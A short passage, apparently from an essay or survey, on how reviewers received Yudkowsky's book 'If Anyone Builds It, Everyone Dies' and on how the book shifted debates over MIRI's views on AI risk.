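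Readers also disagreed about whether the book was clear. One outsider, in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, had not found a simple argument for Yudkowsky's position in his million or more words of older posts, but "mostly got it" from the book. Another reviewer, in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had expected a clear explanation of how modern AI works and why current safety efforts are likely to fail, and was disappointed. Kraus, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), criticized the argument itself for leaving questions open, an objection a reader can make without misunderstanding it.

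The book seems to have changed what people dispute about MIRI's beliefs more than it reduced the disputes. Barnett and MIRI's staff had to argue over a decade of papers, talks and web pages, in terms that MIRI had partly abandoned. Collier and Harms could refer to a single book, and Collier withdrew her inaccurate wording after one reply. They then argued about which premises the conclusion needs, which they could not settle by quoting the book.
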